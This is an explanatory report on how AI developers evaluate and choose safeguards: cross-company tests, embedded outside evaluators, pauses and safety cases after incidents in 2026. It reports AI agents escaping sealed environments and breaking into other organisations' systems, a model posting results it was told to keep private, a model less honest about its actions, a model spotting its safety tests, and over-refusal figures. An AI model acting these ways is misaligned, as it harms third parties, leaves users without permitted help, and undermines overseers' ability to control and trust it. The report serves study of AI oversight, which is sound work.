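Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how one copy of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations and another graded them, usually without being told which model it was grading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, if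 their standing instructions encouraged them to comply. A simple request was usually enough. o3 resisted misuse better, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, and found the clearest difference on factual questions. Without web search, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. The two OpenAI models refused far less often but made more errors. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models.

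On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Each right answer earns one point, and each wrong answer loses points according to how much harm it does. If a wrong answer loses two points, the cautious model scores −15 and the bold one −50. If it loses half a point, they score 7.5 and 25. Somebody therefore has to decide how bad an error is before the test can show which model is better, as Google had to do for its probes.

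OpenAI also found that its automatic grader could mislead. On 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, the Claude models seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which had marked some tactful refusals as failures. They also ran 13 scenarios that tempted a model to break rules and lie about it, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Average rates of such behaviour stayed below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

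Each company reported improvements, but neither attributed a new safeguard to the other's findings. OpenAI said that GPT-5 resisted misuse better and flattered users less, and partly credited the first improvement to a training method called Safe Completions. GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the tests ended, so the tests probably came too late to affect its training much. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.1 had made significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy, and that it had changed Claude's standing instructions, which should reduce sycophancy further. Both companies said the exercise also helped them re-examine their own tests.

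The exercise tested models much more than techniques. The companies switched off some of their external safeguards and compared whole models that differed in many ways. OpenAI came closest to testing a technique when it asked models to tutor students in mathematics without giving away the answers. Its API has a separate channel for instructions from the company that builds a product. Using this channel raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the channel out of the main comparison to keep it fair. That was reasonable for comparing models, but a developer deciding whether to build such a channel would need the excluded result.

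### Outside testers and shared tools

An outside team can test several developers without any of them opening its systems to a competitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence about how the companies control their AI agents.

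Each company received a private report. According to METR, companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence it disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. On its *Featured Research* page, METR says it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free. METR was estimating a risk and did not set out to compare safeguards, so its results do not directly show which technique a company should adopt.

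Governments pay for some testing too. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and gave OpenAI the findings first. They measured what o1 could do, which helps a developer decide how much protection a model needs but not whether a particular safeguard works. The UK institute has since tested safeguards directly, and its attack on two unnamed companies' classifiers led both to start work on countermeasures. This is the clearest case here of an outside test changing more than one company's defences.

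A developer can also publish its test materials. Alongside the 2025 exercise, Anthropic worked to release several of its own, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can complete a harmful task without a monitor noticing. The developer pays to build the materials, and anyone who uses them can keep the results private. Bowman and colleagues expected this approach to spread more easily than closely coordinated testing, which takes a lot of organising. Finished techniques can spread in the same way. For example, OpenAI now marks its images and audio with Google's watermark.

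The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, offers a more private route. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, described in the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Capabilities of concern include skill at cyberattacks and knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

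Sharing jailbreaks can save a company much of the effort of testing, although it is not joint testing. Once one member of the Frontier Model Forum has found a jailbreak, the others can run it against their own classifiers with very little work. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. Only the members see what they exchange, so outsiders cannot check which safeguards changed as a result.

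### Sharing the cost of a trial

Suppose three companies are considering a technique. A trial costs $3 million, and its result would be worth $2 million to each of them. A company that ran the trial alone would lose $1 million, so none does, although the result is worth $6 million to the three together. If they split the cost equally, each pays $1 million and comes out $1 million ahead.

But each company would gain even more if the other two paid. The table shows the gains in millions of dollars, assuming that the paying companies split the cost equally and that all three see the result.

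| Number of companies that pay | Gain for each company that pays | Gain for each company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A company that expects both others to pay gains 1 by joining them and 2 by staying out. If it expects only one of them to pay, it gains 0.5 by joining and 2 by staying out. If it expects neither to pay, it loses 1 by joining. Staying out is better in every case, so all three wait and the trial never happens.

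The companies can avoid this by signing a contract that lets the trial go ahead only if all three pay. A company that refuses then gets 0 instead of 1. If the contract required only two to pay, each company would still hope to be the one that didn't. The companies that paid could also keep the result from any that didn't, but sharing a finished result costs almost nothing, and the excluded company's users might go without a useful safeguard.

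A trial is usually worth most to the company whose model it uses. Suppose the result is worth 2 to that company and 1 to each of the others. The total value of 4 is still more than the cost of 3, but if the companies split the cost equally, the other two gain nothing. If the first company pays 1.5 and the others pay 0.75 each, it gains 0.5 and they gain 0.25 each. To agree on such shares, the companies need to know what the result is worth to each of them, but each has a reason to understate its own figure.

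Several laboratories could split the prize money for an attack competition in the same way. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the winners of its public challenge in February 2025, so three sponsors would pay about $18,000 each for the same prizes. But participants spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's system alone, and the same effort divided among three systems would give each sponsor only about 1,230 hours of testing. Each sponsor would therefore get less evidence unless attacks on one system also worked on the others or the larger event drew more participants. The sponsors would also have to agree on who sees a successful attack first, because a method that beats one company's classifier might beat another's before that company could respond.

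### Why companies hold back

A test designed for one company's model may not work properly on another's. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, which required them to call outside tools in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly for that reason. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible with the software. When OpenAI tested Claude, it used several tests it had developed by searching for weaknesses in its own models, so Claude may have looked stronger than it would have after a similar search.

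Techniques can be just as hard to transfer. Another company could copy the design of an activation probe, but it would have to train the probe on its own model and retest it. A classifier that reads only text is easier to transfer, though its error rates would depend on the new company's users.

Companies also worry about publicity, because a developer that lets a competitor publish its model's failures may lose customers to that competitor. In 2025 both companies avoided precise rankings, and OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. The technical problems justified this caution, but it also made the results less useful to anyone choosing between two approaches to safety.

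Trade secrets are harder to deal with, since information that shows how safe a model is can also reveal how a company built it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that on-site outside evaluators could take such information to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for anyone to compare two companies' safeguards from direct knowledge of both.

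Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, generally forbids competitors to fix prices or restrict supply, and it can also prohibit them from exchanging commercially sensitive information. Splitting the cost of a safety test is easier to defend than a joint promise to withhold products until they pass it, because the promise would directly reduce competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the members' own lawyers helped define what they would share, and the Forum says its procedures ensure antitrust compliance. These are the industry's own legal judgements, and a competition authority could disagree.

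### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

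Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. Reuters reported that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

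Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

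Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, while nonprofits in its planned pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. That rule would remove one reason to be lenient but leave open who should pay for evaluations. Computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators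 need a viable business model.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and accounts by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

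| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the systems that control them, and whether existing safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with selected models and pre-approved staff |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
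| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These assessments should reveal more about techniques than the 2025 exercise did. Apollo and METR will examine the safeguards that OpenAI largely left out of its exchange with Anthropic, including agent monitoring. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss some kinds of deception, OpenAI would have reason to distrust earlier results for any technique it judged by those tests. But each assessor looks at one company at a time, so nobody is yet running the same technique on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

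Critics objected that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that they get less access than employees have.

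An earlier investigation shows how much access can matter. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They found gaps in the data and ended up making three visits totaling six days, receiving a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

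Employees may be cautious too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, CNBC reported. Whichever account is right, staff who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an assessor about a safeguard that isn't working. Apollo Research has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should at least be able to learn about such restrictions.

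## Safeguards adopted after the incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents that came to light that summer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two at OpenAI. On 20 July the company disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and had posted them online. The next day it announced that models it was testing without their usual safeguards had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered real computer systems on three occasions, because an outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests.

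### What the companies stopped

OpenAI had already stopped its staff from using the model that posted its results. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, rebuilt the safeguards to judge a whole series of actions as well as each one, and then put the model back into use with these limits.

Both companies also interrupted training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) explain its August decisions, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains Anthropic's. The table also includes two later pauses.

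| What the company stopped | Condition for restarting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August, with some smaller runs still on hold |
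| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | Resumed on 1 October after 11 days, without internet access |
| Anthropic: outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models | Testers commit to a list of precautions | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | A classifier that detects attempts to escape, plus manual review of some environments | Most resumed after several weeks |
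| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and safety | Moved from November to January at the earliest |

The break-in was only one reason for OpenAI's August pause. On 7 August the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company's policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down even without the incident.

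OpenAI and Anthropic differed less in practice about pausing than they seemed to in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But Anthropic disclosed in a post at the end of the month that it had suspended some of its own training for several weeks.

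In the spring, before the incidents, Anthropic made its largest known reassignment of staff, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. In April Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairing them. This work made Anthropic's own systems more secure, but the company admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, which is where the July incidents happened.

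In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the new model was less honest about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI dropped the model because it did worse than its predecessor on internal tests, not because of a break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it lost a product and some training but kept the pretraining.

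### Who could check the conditions, and what the pauses cost

Outsiders could check very little of this. For nearly every item in the table, the company that set the condition also decided whether the condition was met. The exception is Anthropic's list of precautions for outside testers, which the testers can see. It requires, for example, that they confirm before each evaluation that the test environment has no internet access, and that a monitor end any run in which the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

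On 18 August, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before continuing its largest training run. When it announced the restart, it said new safety and security requirements were in place. It published test results for Astra but none for the run, which was training a later version.

On 23 October, three weeks after resuming training, OpenAI explained the end of its September pause. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI plans to keep its training runs offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet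 access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those safeguards would be.

Another reason Anthropic's delay of pretraining is hard to verify is that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. But the post also notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The author believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

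Neither company gave a dollar figure for the pauses in its August posts, though OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate excludes the value of the delayed training. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. OpenAI may be able to reduce that figure, since Anthropic eventually cut most of the computing that its jailbreak classifiers needed. However, OpenAI's monitors have to follow long tasks, which may take more computing than checking single answers.

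Delay also gives competitors time to catch up. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Some safeguards also inconvenience customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with monitors that can stop a task in progress, and warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work.

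### How an incident changes the estimate

Of the three numbers that make up a safeguard's benefit, an incident mainly changes the estimate of how often harm would otherwise occur.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its agents will break into another company about once in ten years, and a 10% chance that they will do so about once a year. It expects 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 break-ins a year. Then one happens within six months. The probability of at least one break-in in that time is about 4.9% at the lower rate and 39.3% at the higher one, so the probability that the higher rate is correct rises to

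(0.1 × 0.393) / (0.1 × 0.393 + 0.9 × 0.049) ≈ 0.47.

The developer now expects about 0.52 break-ins a year, almost three times as many as before the incident. If each break-in does $100 million of harm, a safeguard that stops half of them is worth $26 million a year, up from $9.5 million. If the safeguard costs $15 million a year, the developer should have rejected it before the incident but should adopt it now, even though it is no more effective.

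Many of the safeguards that companies adopted after July already existed in some form, which fits this pattern. OpenAI was monitoring its riskiest training runs and internal deployments, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Its later tests indicated that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had switched such safeguards off because testers can't measure how well a model attacks computers if it refuses to try. Strong containment and outside monitoring are particularly valuable in these tests because they can limit the damage without changing what the model can do.

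The lack of known incidents before July was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A letter from the Office of Representative Casar in the US Congress points out that Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's review of past activity has since led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Recorded incidents can rise when companies look harder, even if the models behave no worse, so a developer cannot judge a new safeguard simply by counting incidents before and after it.

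### Testing a safeguard on the incident that prompted it

In October OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring system on the agents' recorded activity from July to see whether the system would have stopped the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, so staff would have had time to stop them.

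Checking the monitor against the July records is a useful minimum test, because a monitor that missed those events would be inadequate. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened in July, so passing is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident. Recordings also can't show what agents would do after staff tried to stop them. And the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the system raises in an ordinary week, so a monitor that raised an alarm every hour would also have passed.

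Developers who choose safeguards by such replays will tend to favour those that closely fit the last event. Suppose a specialised safeguard stops 95% of break-ins like the last one but only 10% of other kinds, while a general one stops half of every kind. The specialised safeguard will look much better in a replay. But if only 30% of future break-ins resemble the last one, it will stop 35.5% of all future break-ins (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 10%), compared with 50% for the general one. The specialised safeguard is the better choice only if more than about 47% of future break-ins resemble the last one.

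In July 2026, agents at OpenAI exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed environment, whereas the environment in Anthropic's cases was open by mistake. In September, a model at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The September alarm is better evidence than the July replay because the event was new and the system was already running. But one detection in one attempt is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any true detection rate above 5%. To show at the same confidence level that a system detects at least 95% of incidents, a developer would need about 59 independent new incidents without a miss (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The developer would also have to know about any incidents the system missed, and in real use may never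 learn of them.

Red-teaming helps with both problems, since the testers know what they attempted. Before it resumed training in October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. A less trivial route may still exist. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored.

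A developer can also turn an incident into a new test, in which the model is free to act differently from the original agents. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is evidence of a real improvement, at least in this situation. However, 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. A model may leave a target alone because it suspects it is being tested.

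Tests based on past failures can still be useful. OpenAI found that improving its long-running model's results on such tests led to safer behaviour in use. Anthropic also added tests of this kind, including an attack exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules, after its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. But it said the most worrying behaviour was still difficult to find before release.

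Developers could learn more about whether a safeguard works by testing it on incidents they did not use to design it. OpenAI presumably now has records of many incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in. It could use half of them to improve its monitors and the other half to test them. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it retrained a classifier on earlier attacks and tested it on later ones.

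### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training as part of development.

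Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer arguing for a training run would have to show that it is not rewarding the model for cheating, that the environment will contain the model if it misbehaves, and that monitors will raise an alarm in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep records that nobody can alter, and would block a run if the model recognised tests more often than a set limit. The proposed guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

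A safety case is most useful if it explains how these protections could fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to escape during a run, a 5% chance that the environment fails to hold it, and a 10% chance that the monitors miss the escape. If the three are independent, the probability of an undetected escape is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be better at evading the monitors. If they miss half of such escapes, the probability rises to one in 400. Testing each part separately would not reveal this difference, as with Google's cascade.

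Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. If each of three reviewers has an independent 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. If each also wrongly rejects 5% of safe runs, the company will block about 14% of its safe runs. But the reviewers would read the same document and work for the same employer, so they would probably miss many of the same flaws. To counter some of the pressure to approve, OpenAI would include safety in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run.

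Under the proposal, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time. OpenAI had already told staff in August to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that such an alarm was false. Such pauses are easy to justify with the rule p × B > C. If a short pause costs $100,000 and a break-in does $100 million of harm, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than a 0.1% chance of being real.

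OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it reached customers. The company had already begun requiring an alignment test before wider internal use of Astra. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases. thezvi doubted the September proposal would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be a great improvement.

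The proposal's main advantage over the summer's pauses is that the company would have to justify continuing a training run, whereas in July training went on until something went wrong. Putting the justification in writing would also give an outside evaluator a specific argument to criticise. But as OpenAI described the proposal, the company's own managers would approve the run.

### A fixed waiting period

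On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a simpler rule in an essay. After training a model that goes beyond existing ones, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to improve later models. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* explains that he wants to slow a process in which AI systems improve themselves and use the gains to improve further. He also announced the delay of pretraining to January in the essay, and said it was not a response to any incident. Tech Trenches reports that he also wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

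The wait lasts 14 days regardless of whether anyone judges the model safe, so a company under commercial pressure cannot shorten it by lowering its standards. But it also ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. Its value depends on how quickly tests reveal problems. If a serious fault has a 5% chance of coming to light each day, Anthropic would find it within 14 days about 51% of the time, and within 60 days about 95% of the time. For a subtler fault with a 1% daily chance, the chances are about 13% and 45%.

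As a speed limit, the rule has little effect now but would matter more if development became much faster. If a new generation of models takes 90 days, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle by at most 16%, and by less in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model. If AI systems could produce a successor in 14 days, the same wait would double the cycle. If each new model built the next, the wait would also limit them to at most 26 generations a year, however capable they became.

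The rule exempts research on alignment, security and safety, so Anthropic must decide which projects count as making models more capable. Many projects could count as either safety or capabilities research. For example, fixing a training task that rewards cheating makes a model more honest and may also make it a better programmer. An outside evaluator would therefore need to see what researchers were using the model for, as well as when its training ended.

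## Who sets the threshold, and by what rule

Anthropic set its own 14-day wait, although Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days. Companies have likewise made most of the decisions in these cases by judging for themselves how much safety is enough. Whether a company judges well depends partly on whom it is trying to satisfy.

### A safety budget and what it buys

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* presents a model for deciding which safety work is worth doing. It assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and that it chooses the techniques that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. If both assumptions hold, researchers can make AI safer by inventing techniques that reduce risk more for the same loss of usefulness, and anyone with influence can help by persuading the developer to give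 up more usefulness.

The author thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. One shares the author's worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks letting it catch up would be disastrous. The other is less worried but makes concessions to people who are. For example, if valuable employees threaten to quit, management might agree to any changes they want up to a fixed total cost. The employees would then choose the changes they believe reduce risk most for that cost.

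The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous. The company then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy those people, and the result may have little to do with risk. The invented figures below illustrate how large the difference can be.

| Technique | Cost | Risk removed | Approval gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Monitoring of internal agents | 4 | 8 | 2 |
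| Training-data filter | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Much stricter refusals | 5 | 2 | 10 |

With a budget of 10, a company that wants to reduce risk buys the probe, the monitoring and the filter, and removes 16 units of risk. A company that wants approval buys the stricter refusals and the filter, and removes 7. Even with a budget of 5, the first company would remove 11 units, more than the second removes with 10, so a company's spending on safety is a poor guide to how safe its models are.

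Employees, outside assessors and governments can all distort the choice in this way. Staff may be angry about a minor problem. Assessors have to focus on risks they can demonstrate to their audience, so the company works on those. Lawmakers have to choose a countermeasure in advance and prefer one that an inspector can check, such as the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated text.

In theory, a regulator could restore efficient choices by capping total risk, for instance by forbidding any company to impose more than a set chance per year of AI taking control from humans. The company could then meet the cap in the least costly way. The author doubts this will happen, because he expects companies to impose risks of 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find insane if they believed the figures. He expects companies to use inaccurate risk assessments to meet any official limit.

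When the model fails, the author recommends judging each proposal by how easily people could get a company to adopt it, as well as by its cost and benefit. It helps if the proposal is easy to explain and outsiders can check compliance. He also favours techniques that still work when a company applies them half-heartedly. This is one reason he likes AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage an AI could do if it turned against its developer. Outsiders can test those limits more easily than they can test the AI's intentions.

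### Harm that the developer does not pay for

Even a developer that spends efficiently may set its budget too low, because it pays most of the cost of a safeguard but would bear only part of the harm. If the developer's share of the harm is s, the rule p × B > C becomes

s × p × B > C.

Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and should prevent $10 million of harm. Society would gain $6 million. If the developer would pay for only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own benefit is $2.5 million, so it rejects the safeguard. The developer's share of the harm is likely to be smallest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A company worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage would bear at most a tenth of it.

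*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. It attributes the gap to this division of rewards and risks. The ratio alone doesn't prove that companies spend too little on safety, since nobody knows what the right ratio would be, but the incentive the article describes is real.

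Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers to buy secure products, and a way to recover tax benefits from unsafe developers. In the example, a $1.5 million credit would reduce the developer's cost to the amount it gains from the safeguard, and a larger credit would make the safeguard profitable. They prefer this to ordinary regulation because American policymakers fear that rules binding only American companies would help China. However, a tax authority would have to define safety research, and companies would favour whatever qualified.

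Developers can also protect too much, since wrongly refused users bear part of the harm. A toxicologist who can't get an answer may lose a day's work while the developer loses almost nothing. For catastrophic risks, though, developers are more likely to protect too little, because refused customers can complain or leave, while most victims of a biological attack would never have been customers.

### Whether voluntary safeguards slow only careful companies

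Some advocates of regulation argue that if safeguards are voluntary, the most capable models could end up coming from the companies with the fewest safeguards. In their view, careful companies lose some time and computing power to each new safeguard they adopt, so companies that ignore safeguards move ahead. Investors then favour the faster companies, whose better models also help them build the next generation.

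This argument holds only if safeguards set a company back enough to change who leads, and many do not. Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifiers add about 1% to computing, which would not make any company fall behind. Delay is more serious. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei called the six-week postponement substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. The gap between American and Chinese models is generally longer, at six to 12 months.

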